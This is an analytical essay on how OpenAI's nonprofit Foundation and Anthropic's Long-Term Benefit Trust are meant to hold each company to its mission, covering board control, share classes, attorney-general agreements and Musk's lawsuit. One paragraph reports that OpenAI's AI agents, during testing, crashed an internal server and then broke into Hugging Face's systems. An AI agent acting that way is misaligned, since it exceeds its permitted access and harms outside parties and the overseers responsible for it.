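Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI as a Delaware nonprofit in December 2015. They said that research free from financial obligations could focus on doing good, and they announced pledges of $1 billion. Donors gave only about $130 million, including $38 million from Musk, who left the board in 2018.

In March 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control and began to take investors' money. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. If a $10 million investment came to be worth $3 billion, for example, the investor would take $1 billion and the nonprofit the other $2 billion. OpenAI expected to set lower multiples for later investors, and it advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

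In OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023), Altman gave two reasons for the cap. It would share the benefits of AGI with the public, and it would remove the incentive to "capture value without bound" and take catastrophic risks. The second reason applies only to investors near the cap. An investor whose $10 million has become $1 billion gains nothing from a risky release, but one whose stake has grown to only $50 million wants growth as much as any other stockholder.

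OpenAI could also raise the caps on investors' returns. The Economist reported in 2023 that the company had decided to raise them by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, the $1 billion cap on a $10 million stake would reach about $2.5 billion by 2030 and $6.2 billion by 2035. Few investments grow by 20% a year for decades, so caps that rise this fast may never limit anyone's returns.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

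The nonprofit's board used its power openly on 17 November 2023, when it dismissed Altman and said only that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Investors had no vote on the board, and although some considered suing, no court reversed the decision. Altman came back five days later, after the staff threatened to follow him to Microsoft. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

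It is hard to tell which promise, if any, the board was defending when it dismissed Altman. WilmerHale, a law firm that OpenAI hired to review the dismissal, concluded in March 2024 that it resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in May 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If she is right, the directors could not have known whether OpenAI was keeping its promises, because they depended on its managers for that information.

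The board had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, but it had no successor the staff would accept and no public case to present to them. A nonprofit would need both to enforce a costly promise.

### The plan to end nonprofit control

On 27 December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. A public benefit corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would do charitable work in fields such as health care and education. Investors made the old structure expensive to keep. SoftBank, for example, agreed in March 2025 to lead a $40 billion investment that could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI did not reorganise by the end of the year.

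OpenAI could negotiate with its investors over the caps, but it also had to satisfy the officials who supervise charities. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened a review in October 2024 and hired a financial adviser, Moelis & Company, to analyse the deal. Under Delaware law she represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", as the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) notes. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, also investigated, and in April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned him to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) accused the petitioners of "serious misconceptions". By then OpenAI had already given way on the main point, announcing on 5 May, after pressure from Jennings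 and Bonta, that the nonprofit would stay in control.

OpenAI completed its reorganisation on 28 October 2025. Not For Private Gain, the campaign that had opposed the original plan, compared the result with what came before:

| | 2019 structure | December 2024 plan | October 2025 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Full control of the business | A minority stockholder's votes | Appoints directors, can halt releases on safety grounds |
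| If profit and mission conflict | Mission comes first | Directors balance them | Mission alone on safety and security, otherwise directors balance them |
| Investors' returns | Capped | No caps | No caps |
| Nonprofit's financial share | About 2%, plus everything above the caps | Roughly 9% to 19% | 26%, plus a warrant |

OpenAI valued the 26% stake at about $130 billion, which put the whole company at $500 billion. The warrant entitles the Foundation to more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within fifteen years, which would take average growth of about 16.6% a year. OpenAI has not said how many shares the Foundation would get.

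Whether the Foundation gained from the exchange depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. OpenAI never published the value at which all its investors would have reached their caps, so suppose it was $1 trillion. Under a simplified version of the old terms, the nonprofit would get 2% of OpenAI's value up to $1 trillion and everything above that. Under the new terms, it gets 26% of the total, excluding the warrant. If OpenAI is worth $500 billion, the nonprofit's share is $10 billion under the old terms and $130 billion under the new ones. The two shares are equal at about $1.32 trillion. At $5 trillion, its share is about $4 trillion under the old terms and $1.3 trillion under the new ones. The Foundation is therefore much richer in most futures, but it gave up most of its claim on the extreme success that OpenAI had designed the cap for.

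The Foundation's holdings were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, including $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The Foundation made about $41 million in grants that year. Slashdot covered the holdings under the headline *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

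Nearly all of this wealth depends on OpenAI's share price, which affects how the Foundation would judge a proposal to make more money. If a nonprofit owned 26% of the hypothetical company that gains $10 billion by breaking its no-ads promise, the nonprofit would gain $2.6 billion to spend on curing diseases, and its directors could sincerely decide that ads served the mission. Not For Private Gain raises a similar concern about safety, because the warrant rewards the Foundation for rapid growth when the public might prefer caution.

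### What the California agreement requires

Both attorneys general could demand terms because OpenAI needed them not to object to the deal, much as the European Commission could when Google wanted to buy Fitbit. California Attorney General Bonta said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that he had secured concessions to protect the charitable assets and put safety first. The concessions are in a 28-clause agreement between OpenAI's nonprofit and the California Attorney General (2025).

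The Foundation keeps control through its Class N shares. While it holds them, only its board appoints the company's directors, and the board can also remove them (clause 2). The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, sell itself or issue more Class N shares (clause 7). But clause 2 also lets the Foundation give up its Class N shares, so it could vote to stop guarding the mission.

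Class N is separate from the Foundation's 26% of the ordinary shares. Bracy and Aguilar (2026) point out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could sell the whole 26% and still control the board. But Not For Private Gain found that the company's charter also lets stockholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any twelve months. If that means two-thirds of all the shares and the Foundation votes its 26% against, about 90% of the remaining shares would have to support a removal. If the Foundation sold its 26%, it could still choose replacements, but investors could remove directors much more easily.

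For safety and security decisions, Clause 8 replaces a PBC's usual balancing duty with a requirement that the company's directors consider only the mission. They "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders". The rule's reach depends on what counts as safety and security, which OpenAI's public documents do not define.

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it (clause 11). Its chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend board meetings and receives the information the directors get (clause 10). This partly answers Toner's complaint about 2023, because at least one person outside the company's board now has a right to that information.

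The Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a material reduction in the rights of its Class N shares (clause 19). The 21 days start only when the notice contains all the material facts (clause 20). The attorney general has no veto, so he would have to use that time to prepare a lawsuit if he wanted to stop the change. By comparison, Kydland and Prescott suggested a two-year delay before changes to a government's rules take effect.

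The San Francisco Superior Court decides disputes over the agreement (clause 24), and OpenAI cannot end it without the attorney general's written consent (clause 27). These terms make the agreement much more binding than a blog post. But its strength depends on who holds the elected office of attorney general, since a later attorney general could agree to release OpenAI. The public would have no say, because clause 23 confines the agreement's terms to the two parties.

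No clause restricts advertising, prices or investors' returns. The closest is clause 12, which commits OpenAI to keep reducing risks to teenagers and others. The company's directors could therefore treat ads in ChatGPT like any other business decision. The Foundation could have stopped the ads only by replacing directors or threatening to.

Delaware set largely the same conditions in a statement of no objection. The conditions give the Foundation access to the company's research, models and staff, and require advance notice of major governance changes. California's agreement also names a court and requires both sides' consent to end it. Jennings can also sue on behalf of the nonprofit's beneficiaries, and she has said her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom".

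### Who sits on the two boards

The Foundation's power to appoint the company's directors means less if the same people sit on both boards. In November 2025, Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. The others owe a duty to the mission as Foundation directors but must also weigh stockholders' interests as company directors, except on safety. OpenAI deals with this through yearly training, given by the company's own compliance chief and outside lawyers. Not For Private Gain argued that even conscientious directors would struggle to keep the roles separate, but it called the final arrangement a substantial improvement on the original plan.

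The agreement required that, by late October 2026, a second director sit only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined on 9 September. He wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, and that outsiders should judge OpenAI by behaviour they can verify. According to the campaigners' *OpenAI Report Card*, two of the eleven directors serve only the Foundation, so the nine who also serve the company can outvote them.

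The agreement also requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent, but clause 15 lets the company's board decide who qualifies. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are prominent OpenAI customers. *OpenAI Report Card* also lists a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, own shares. These ties don't prove that anyone voted for the wrong reasons, but they do mean that most of the people responsible for putting the mission first have another interest in OpenAI's commercial success.

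Not For Private Gain (2026) checked the twenty main commitments in September, shortly before Christiano's appointment. It judged that OpenAI was meeting five and presumed that it was meeting another eight, for lack of any public sign to the contrary. It listed one as partly met and three as too early or too uncertain to call. The remaining three were possible breaches:

- the rule that only the mission counts on safety and security
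- the duty to give the Foundation enough staff and resources
- the requirement for a majority of independent directors

These judgements come from opponents of the restructuring. They rely on many presumptions, partly because outsiders cannot see the contract that gives the safety committee its approval right or the record of the company's meetings with the attorney general's office.

The best evidence that the arrangement works is Kolter's testimony in Musk's lawsuit. He said his committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed, that its requests for more data had held up a release at other times, and that he recalled no resistance from the company. OpenAI has not disclosed which models were delayed or for how long. Delays still cost money when rivals release models every few weeks, so the committee has made OpenAI give something up, which the ad principles have rarely done.

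The attack on Hugging Face in July is evidence against effective nonprofit control. OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity by its AI agents to a test on 27 June and decided they did not have to stop it. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later, and the agents then broke into Hugging Face's systems. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warnings. It found no sign that the Foundation had staff dedicated to overseeing the company, and the Foundation still had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company "ensures safety".

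In late September OpenAI shelved a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it fell short in alignment tests. The company attributed the decision to its own standards, so it is unclear what part the committee played. The yearly public report that clause 17 requires might have explained this, but OpenAI appears not to have published one by early December 2026, more than a year after the reorganisation.

### A shorter mission and a forgotten pledge

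OpenAI's tax returns used to give its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The 2024 return says only that the mission is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity" (Willison, 2026, *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*). Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofits at Tufts University, told Fortune (2026) that without an explicit mention of safety, it would be "hard to hold their boards accountable for it".

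The loss of "safely" probably matters less than it seems. The shorter wording goes back to the OpenAI Charter of 2018, and OpenAI says the words changed "to serve the same goal". Clause 8 also gives the directors a specific duty on safety, which the tax return never did. The deletion of the phrase about financial return has had less attention but bears more directly on the business model, because someone could have cited that phrase to argue that ads in ChatGPT conflicted with the nonprofit's purpose. The 2024 return still records that OpenAI's related companies are "legally bound to pursue" the nonprofit's mission, but the mission now contains nothing about money.

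OpenAI's most unusual promise, made in its Charter, was to stop competing with and start assisting a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" if that project came close to building AGI first. OpenAI feared that a race in the late stages of AGI development would leave no time for safety precautions. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

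Under the pledge, OpenAI decides whether a rival is safety-conscious, whether it is ahead and how good its chances of success are, and the details would depend on "case-by-case agreements". OpenAI could therefore decline to help every competitor without openly breaking its word. But the situation that would trigger the pledge no longer looks remote. Altman has said he expects OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026, and its closest rivals have models of similar strength.

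In April 2026 OpenAI published a new set of five principles in *Our principles*. Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* observed that they omit the pledge to step aside. Under the fifth, adaptability, OpenAI expects to update its positions and promises to be "transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change". This is close to the escape clause in Anthropic's no-ads pledge. In June, OpenAI (2026) described its work as "guided by five core principles", meaning the new ones.

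The Charter is still on OpenAI's website, however, and the California agreement requires the company to publish it as "the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission" (clause 4). Delaware likewise required the company to use the Charter's principles. OpenAI therefore has two sets of principles, and only the older one, the Charter, contains the pledge. The attorneys general could argue that OpenAI must act on the Charter as well as publish it. OpenAI could reply that clause 4 requires only publication. Not For Private Gain argues that the pledge would be legally binding only if it were in the company's corporate charter, which does not contain it.

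OpenAI could also rewrite the Charter. The agreement refers to the text "as published" at a web address, without a date, and does not require 21 days' notice of changes to the Charter. A court might treat rewriting the Charter as a breach, but neither side has had reason to take the question to court.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk took the broadest complaint, that OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit purpose, to federal court in August 2024. He claimed that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had broken a charitable trust and enriched themselves by turning his donations into a for-profit business. He also sued Microsoft, alleging that it had helped them. He wanted any damages to go to a charitable trust and the for-profit structure to be unwound (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

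The trial in Oakland, California, lasted three weeks. Musk's lawyer compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and was selling the Picassos. Altman and Brockman told the jury that Musk had demanded control, stopped giving money when they refused, and sued only after founding a competitor. Musk said he stopped funding OpenAI because of the sort of deception its board later noticed when it dismissed Altman, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

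The jurors settled none of this. According to FindLaw, the law allowed three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Musk therefore had to show that the first claim arose after August 2021 and the second after August 2022. He said he realised what was happening only in 2022, when OpenAI was preparing to take $10 billion from Microsoft, an investment that he argued removed the caps on returns. OpenAI replied that his donations had ended in 2017 and that it had created the for-profit company in 2019.

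On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, the jury found that Musk had sued too late. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that the jurors stopped at the first question on the verdict form. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed the claims. OpenAI's lawyer said afterwards that the facts showed OpenAI to be a "not-for-profit, mission-driven organization". The verdict supports neither that statement nor Musk's claim that his co-founders stole a charity, because the jury decided only whether he had sued in time.

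The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) reported that Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* quoted him as saying that letting the decision stand would create "a precedent to loot charities". His chances look poor because appeals courts rarely disturb findings of fact, such as when a claim became too old, and Gonzalez Rogers said substantial evidence supported this finding.

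### Who can still sue

Most people who care about OpenAI's promises have no legal right, or standing, to sue over them. ChatGPT users are among the mission's intended beneficiaries, but the attorneys general represent them. Other early donors could try Musk's argument but would face the same time limits.

Stockholders can sue over the directors' balancing duty, and suing will become much easier once OpenAI lists its shares. The company has filed its first paperwork for a listing. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than fifty nonprofit, labour and philanthropic groups to which Bracy and Aguilar belong, has asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to make OpenAI tell investors in full how the nonprofit's control could affect them. Full disclosure would help the mission a little, because investors who bought shares knowing that directors must ignore profit in safety decisions would have little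 reason to complain when the directors did so.

The Foundation could enforce its own rights as the holder of the Class N shares and as a party to the contract that gives the safety committee its approval right. But its board would have to authorise any lawsuit, and nine of the board's eleven members are also directors of the company it would be suing.

That leaves the attorneys general. Bonta, California's attorney general, could sue in San Francisco over a breach of the agreement, or argue that the Foundation's directors had neglected their duty to the mission. He gave up his objection to the 2025 reorganisation on condition that OpenAI's information was accurate and complete, and reserved all his other rights. California law also gives him ten years to sue over charitable assets, far longer than Musk had. In May 2026 EyesOnOpenAI (2026) asked him to revisit the deal in light of evidence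 from the Musk trial, and Bracy reports that Bonta's office has confirmed it is investigating OpenAI. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, the office is also investigating the Hugging Face attack.

An attorney general would have a much weaker case against ads in ChatGPT. He would have to argue that ads violate OpenAI's mission of benefiting all of humanity, and OpenAI would answer that the ads pay for free access. A judge would probably leave that choice to the directors.

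## Can a trust hold Anthropic to its mission?

Anthropic has never been a charity, so no attorney general supervises its mission as Bonta and Jennings supervise OpenAI's. In 2023 Anthropic created its own supervisor, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its trustees, of whom there can be up to five, have no financial stake in the company and can elect most of its board. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, it kept the trust but gave its founders new voting powers that limit what the trustees can do.

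### A trust without beneficiaries

Most trusts exist for particular people. If a parent leaves money in trust for a child, the child can sue trustees who misuse it. A purpose trust has no beneficiaries, and its trustees must pursue a stated aim instead. Delaware allows these trusts. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Morley, Berger and Simmerman explain how they designed one as Anthropic's outside lawyers. Its trustees must ensure that Anthropic combines profit with its mission and with the interests of the people its conduct affects.

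That wording copies the balancing duty of a PBC's directors and gives the trustees the same discretion. Fried and Reiter point out that the trustees never have to ignore investors and could always put profit first. OpenAI's directors, by contrast, must disregard profit in safety decisions.

The trust has no beneficiaries who could sue the trustees, so the trust agreement gives that right to Anthropic and to groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. Neither has much reason to sue trustees for being too easy on the company. Fried and Reiter classify the trust as noncharitable, so an attorney general probably has no authority over it.

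The trustees' power comes from a special class of stock, Class T, which has no real financial value but carries the right to elect directors. The trust began with one of five board seats and was to gain a second and a third as time passed or Anthropic raised more money. Anthropic said in 2023 that a young company often works best with few people to consult, and that a gradual start would leave time to correct an untested design. Fried and Reiter read the corporate charter as granting the third seat in May 2027 or once Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever was sooner. Anthropic raised the money before that date, and by February 2026 the trust had the right to fill four of the board's seven seats.

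The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors after consulting the company. They can ask for any information reasonably suited to the trust's purpose, though Anthropic may withhold some of it, for instance to protect customers' confidential data. Anthropic must also notify them before certain major steps. Fried and Reiter say that the notice period is five days and that the trust cannot veto these transactions, whereas the OpenAI Foundation can block a sale of OpenAI.

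For a time, even a majority of the board's seats did not give the trust full control of the board. Under a clause in earlier versions of the charter, some decisions could require either the votes of at least 61% of the directors or the vote of a director elected by investors. Three of five directors is 60% and four of seven is 57%, so the trust's directors could not reach 61% alone. Outsiders could not tell which decisions the clause covered, because the list was in a private agreement with investors.

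### Five kinds of share

Before the listing, Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve a new class of stock for its seven co-founders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration statement that it filed on 26 October, describes the result as a "novel capital and corporate governance structure". It has five classes of common stock:

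| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | 49.9% of the general vote, shared among all holders | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects most of the board | No |
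| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

The final prospectus kept the founders' 50.1% and the trust's majority of the board, as Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports.

Founder control is common in technology companies. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites figures from finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Anthropic's structure separates voting power from economic ownership to an unusual degree. The seven co-founders each own about 240 million Class A shares, which together make up roughly 10% of the company. They have pledged to give away 80% of their holdings, and could keep half the general vote with about 2% of the stock.

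The founders' control has two limits. If most of them cannot agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Their control also ends if fewer than three of the seven remain in the founders' company for 90 days. The trust's share has no expiry date.

Outside investors have very little say. Anthropic warns buyers of Class A stock that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote, including the election of directors. Amazon holds 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, but their Class N shares carry no general vote. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, also bought $26 billion of Class N shares alongside the public offering. Zinner notes that suppliers still have contractual rights, such as conditions on when Anthropic can draw financing, though there is no evidence that any supplier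 has used them to press the company.

### A dispute over the seventh seat

The trust alone chooses three of Anthropic's seven directors, and the general vote, which the founders control, decides another three. The trust nominates the remaining director, but Ortutay reports that nobody can appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which Anthropic expects the founders to control. Nasdaq, where Anthropic is listed, normally requires independent directors to handle nominations. It exempts companies in which one group holds more than half the votes for directors, and Anthropic says it qualifies.

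Suppose the managers want to release a new model and the trustees think it too dangerous. The trustees cannot order a delay. Anthropic states in its filing that they have no authority over day-to-day management or strategy, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. They have to work through the board. If the three directors chosen by the trust alone side with the trustees, and the three elected by stockholders side with the founders, the result depends on the last seat:

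| The seventh director | Vote | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the trustees | 4–3 for delay | The board can hold the model back, or replace the chief executive |
| Agrees with the managers | 4–3 for release | The trustees can propose a replacement, but the committee can refuse |
| Seat is empty | 3–3 | Before the listing, the chief executive could break a tie |

The trustees could quickly replace their other three directors, but in the second case that would not change the count. Stavros Gadinis, a Berkeley law professor, told Ortutay that trustees who disagree with the board must go to the effort of removing directors, and "may not be able to remove a majority".

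The founders face a similar obstacle, because they cannot install a friendly seventh director whom the trust has not nominated. Whoever holds the seat is hard for either side to remove, so the choice of its first occupant matters a great deal. But if the tie-breaking rule survived the listing, an empty seat favours the founders as long as one of them is chief executive, and their committee could keep the seat empty by refusing every nominee.

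This condition on the seventh seat may be new. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by the pseudonymous contributor loops (2026), described the rules in force three weeks before the October filing and mentioned no such committee. By that account, the trust chose four directors freely, so the listing may have ended its full control of a board majority.

### Who can overrule the trustees

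The 2023 design included three ways to change the trust. The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change. The trustees and Anthropic's directors could also agree on one, but only until the trust gained the right to elect most of the board. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could also change the trust without the trustees' agreement. Anthropic calls this stockholder override a "failsafe", and Fried and Reiter call it a kill switch.

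Anthropic did not say at first how large the supermajority had to be, only that it would grow as the trust gained power. By late 2025 its charter allowed an override by the holders of 85% of the voting stock. It also allowed one if the holders of 75% of the founders' shares, half of the preferred stock from Anthropic's first large funding round, and 75% of the other voting preferred stock all agreed. The founders could therefore block the three-group vote. They could probably have blocked the 85% vote too, because they each owned a little under 2% of the company in early 2026 and the large holdings of Amazon and Google did not count toward the vote.

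In September 2026 Anthropic amended the charter again. loops found nothing in the new text that would let stockholders override the trust. One clause allowed the Class T stock to become ordinary stock, but only with the trust's consent. loops concluded that any override must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. This is plausible because Delaware law normally gives a class of stock its own vote on any charter amendment that harms its rights, so stockholders who wanted to get past the trustees would have to change the trust itself.

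After the listing, the people who can overrule the trust appear to be the founders and employees acting together, according to the newsletter writer Mowshowitz's (2026) reading of the October filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. That reading fits with Class E, which lets employees vote only on a few protected matters. Mowshowitz's summary does not include the size of the vote they would need. The 2025 percentages no longer answer that question, because they referred partly to preferred stock, and Anthropic's common stock now comes in new classes with different voting rights.

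If the override used the general vote, no supermajority could pass without the founders, because everyone else combined has only 49.9% of the votes. With the founders' support, a two-thirds vote would need about a third of the Class A votes, and an 85% vote would need about 70%. Outside investors could refuse to help the founders remove the trust, but they could not remove it themselves.

### The argument over the failsafe

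Morley and colleagues present the trust as "a kind of modest experiment". They wanted it to last, but because it was so new, they also wanted a way to correct mistakes, including those made by the trustees. Anthropic argued in 2023 that people rarely get such a design right on the first try and that the trust should become harder to undo as AI became more powerful. It said it was not yet ready to recommend the arrangement to others. Allowing for corrections is a reasonable answer to the problem King Darius had when he could not revoke his own decree, since trustees whom nobody can remove might misjudge something important for decades.

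Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, argued in 2024 that the trust might be powerless. The size of the supermajority was still secret, and if a few large investors had enough votes, the trustees could do only what those investors allowed. He then obtained the charter from the State of Delaware. In AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, he called the voting thresholds the only moderately important news in it and wrote that his concerns "all still stand in some form". He counted finding nothing alarming as a small point in Anthropic's favour.

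One version of this worry has since weakened, because Amazon and Google turned out to have no general vote. A high threshold also gives the trustees some protection from investors who dislike what they do. Collecting 85% of the votes takes time and attracts attention, and a stockholder who joined in would have to explain publicly why Anthropic should dismiss the people responsible for its mission.

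Fried and Reiter, writing in May 2026, thought this publicity would make investors use the override sparingly. They doubted that investors would dismiss trustees who were protecting humanity from a real danger, because the investors would face that danger too and would fear criticism or government intervention. Investors would be most likely to act when the trust's directors were behaving unreasonably, as Fried and Reiter think the directors of Ben & Jerry's did. Directors who know this will tend to avoid extreme decisions, so the override can restrain them even if investors never use it.

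Fried and Reiter also accept that this protection has drawbacks. An override makes trustees less able to pursue the mission, and so more likely to do too little. It can also discourage them from making a right decision that most stockholders oppose, and nobody outside would see that they had held back.

The listing changes this argument, because Fried and Reiter were describing a power that belonged to investors. They expected a stock listing to dilute the co-founders and so make it harder for them to stop other investors from using the override. Anthropic instead gave the founders 50.1% of the general vote, which new shares cannot dilute. If Mowshowitz is right, the override now protects the founders and staff from the trustees. A pension fund that buys Class A stock gets little protection from the override unless the founders agree with the fund.

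Giving employees a part in the override could help or hurt the mission. When OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Altman in 2023, nearly all the staff sided with him, and a similar conflict at Anthropic could end in a formal vote to override the trust. Anthropic's employees also hold stock that is now easy to value. But many of them joined because of the company's emphasis on safety, and they know more than any outside investor about what its models can do. A founder who wanted to abolish the trust for a bad reason would have to persuade those colleagues first.

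In Elster's terms, the trust and the founders' share mostly bind other people. Public investors cannot replace the board. The founders have given up less. They accepted that the trust can outvote them if the seventh director agrees with it, but they kept a say in choosing that director and, together with the staff, can overrule the trust.

### Why Hershey and Novo Nordisk have fewer conflicts

Foundations or trusts have controlled several large companies for decades. A charitable trust that supports a school controls about 80% of the votes in the American chocolate maker Hershey. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, which funds medical research, appoints most of the directors of the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk. Fried and Reiter conclude that these examples offer little reassurance to investors in OpenAI, and note that the two companies differ from Anthropic for the same reason.

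The Hershey trustees must keep funding the school, so they want the company to be profitable, as do the other stockholders. The Novo Nordisk Foundation has four objectives. One is to provide a stable basis for the company's business, which it does largely by keeping control. The other three are to support research, hospitals in Denmark and other good causes, all of which need dividends. The foundation's control deters takeovers but doesn't require the company to turn away profitable work. Anthropic's trustees receive none of the company's profit, and their purpose could require them to stop it from earning some.

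A controlling foundation can still clash with other stockholders. In July 2002 Hershey's trustees announced that they would sell the company to diversify the school's investments, and the share price jumped from $62.50 to $78.30. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who feared for jobs in the town of Hershey, got a court order blocking the sale. The trustees gave up and the price fell to $65. The law professors Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff later estimated that blocking the sale cost stockholders about $2.7 billion. An elected official went to court to protect the town, which had no shares, but the public would probably have no such official in a dispute over Anthropic's trust.

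Novo Nordisk shows how much a foundation can do when it alone has the power to choose a company's directors. In October 2025 the foundation disagreed with the board about how fast to change the company, which was losing ground to a rival in weight-loss drugs. The chair and six other directors agreed to leave, and the foundation's own chair took over as the company's chair the following month. The foundation wanted better commercial results, so its wishes largely matched those of ordinary investors.

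Other companies avoid the conflict by having no outside investors. The family that owned Patagonia, the outdoor clothing company, gave its voting shares to a purpose trust in 2022 and the rest to a nonprofit. Foundations and trusts hold nearly all of the German engineering company Bosch. Anthropic could not copy them because it needed outside money from the start. It estimates that the offering and private sale in November raised about $117 billion after fees and expenses.

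### What the trustees have done

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, and Paul Christiano, who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, had worked closely on risks from AI. The other three ran charities. Only Neil Buddy Shah, who leads the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs the trust, is still a trustee.

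Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge of California's supreme court, joined the trust in January 2026. In Anthropic's announcement, Shah said the trust needed leaders who understood geopolitical competition. Lichtenberg's October list did not include Cuéllar. It had one empty seat and four trustees: Shah, the national security specialist Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs.

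None of the four trustees is known mainly for work on AI safety, which Anthropic lists first among their fields of expertise. Mowshowitz says the trust looks like a good governance body, "not an AI safety body". People with general experience of public institutions may be good at choosing directors, which is most of the job. But they would find it harder to tell whether managers had understated a model's dangers, which they would need to know before deciding to replace anyone.

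The trust was slow to use its power over the board. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* records that the trust could elect two of the five directors from July 2024 and three from that November. By then it had chosen only Jay Kreps, a software executive. It added Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in May 2025 and Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, in April 2026.

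Outsiders disagree about who held the trust's fourth seat that spring. Fried and Reiter name Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder. loops puts her among the directors elected by common stockholders and infers that the trust chose Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft. If a co-founder held one of the trust's seats, the founders would have had more influence than one would expect from the formal count.

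Kreps resigned in May 2026, and his seat was still empty on 7 October. That left the trust's directors with three of the board's six filled seats, and Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie. During those months Anthropic was preparing to list its shares, and it filed confidentially on 1 June (Fortune, 2026). So the trust lacked a working majority while the company was deciding how to divide power between the trustees and the founders. The trustees may have had trouble finding a suitable director without conflicts of interest, but they could have appointed someone temporarily.

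There is no public record of the trustees overruling managers, removing a director or objecting to a company decision. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to unilaterally pause development, and no trustee is known to have opposed the change. This could be because the trustees agree with management, or because they raise objections privately and win. Kolter testified under oath that OpenAI's safety committee asked for two delays, but no similar evidence exists for Anthropic's trust.

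loops asked Anthropic to publish the trust agreement and a voting agreement that might require the trust to choose directors in certain ways. Gadinis expects the stock listing itself to bring out more information, because investors will keep asking questions and the company will want to build trust by answering them.

The trust's purpose has also depended on wording that Anthropic can revise. Willison (2026) found that the company's 2021 charter referred to AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions use the phrase "long term benefit". The change probably made little practical difference, since both phrases are broad enough to support most decisions.

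### Could the trust keep ads out of Claude?

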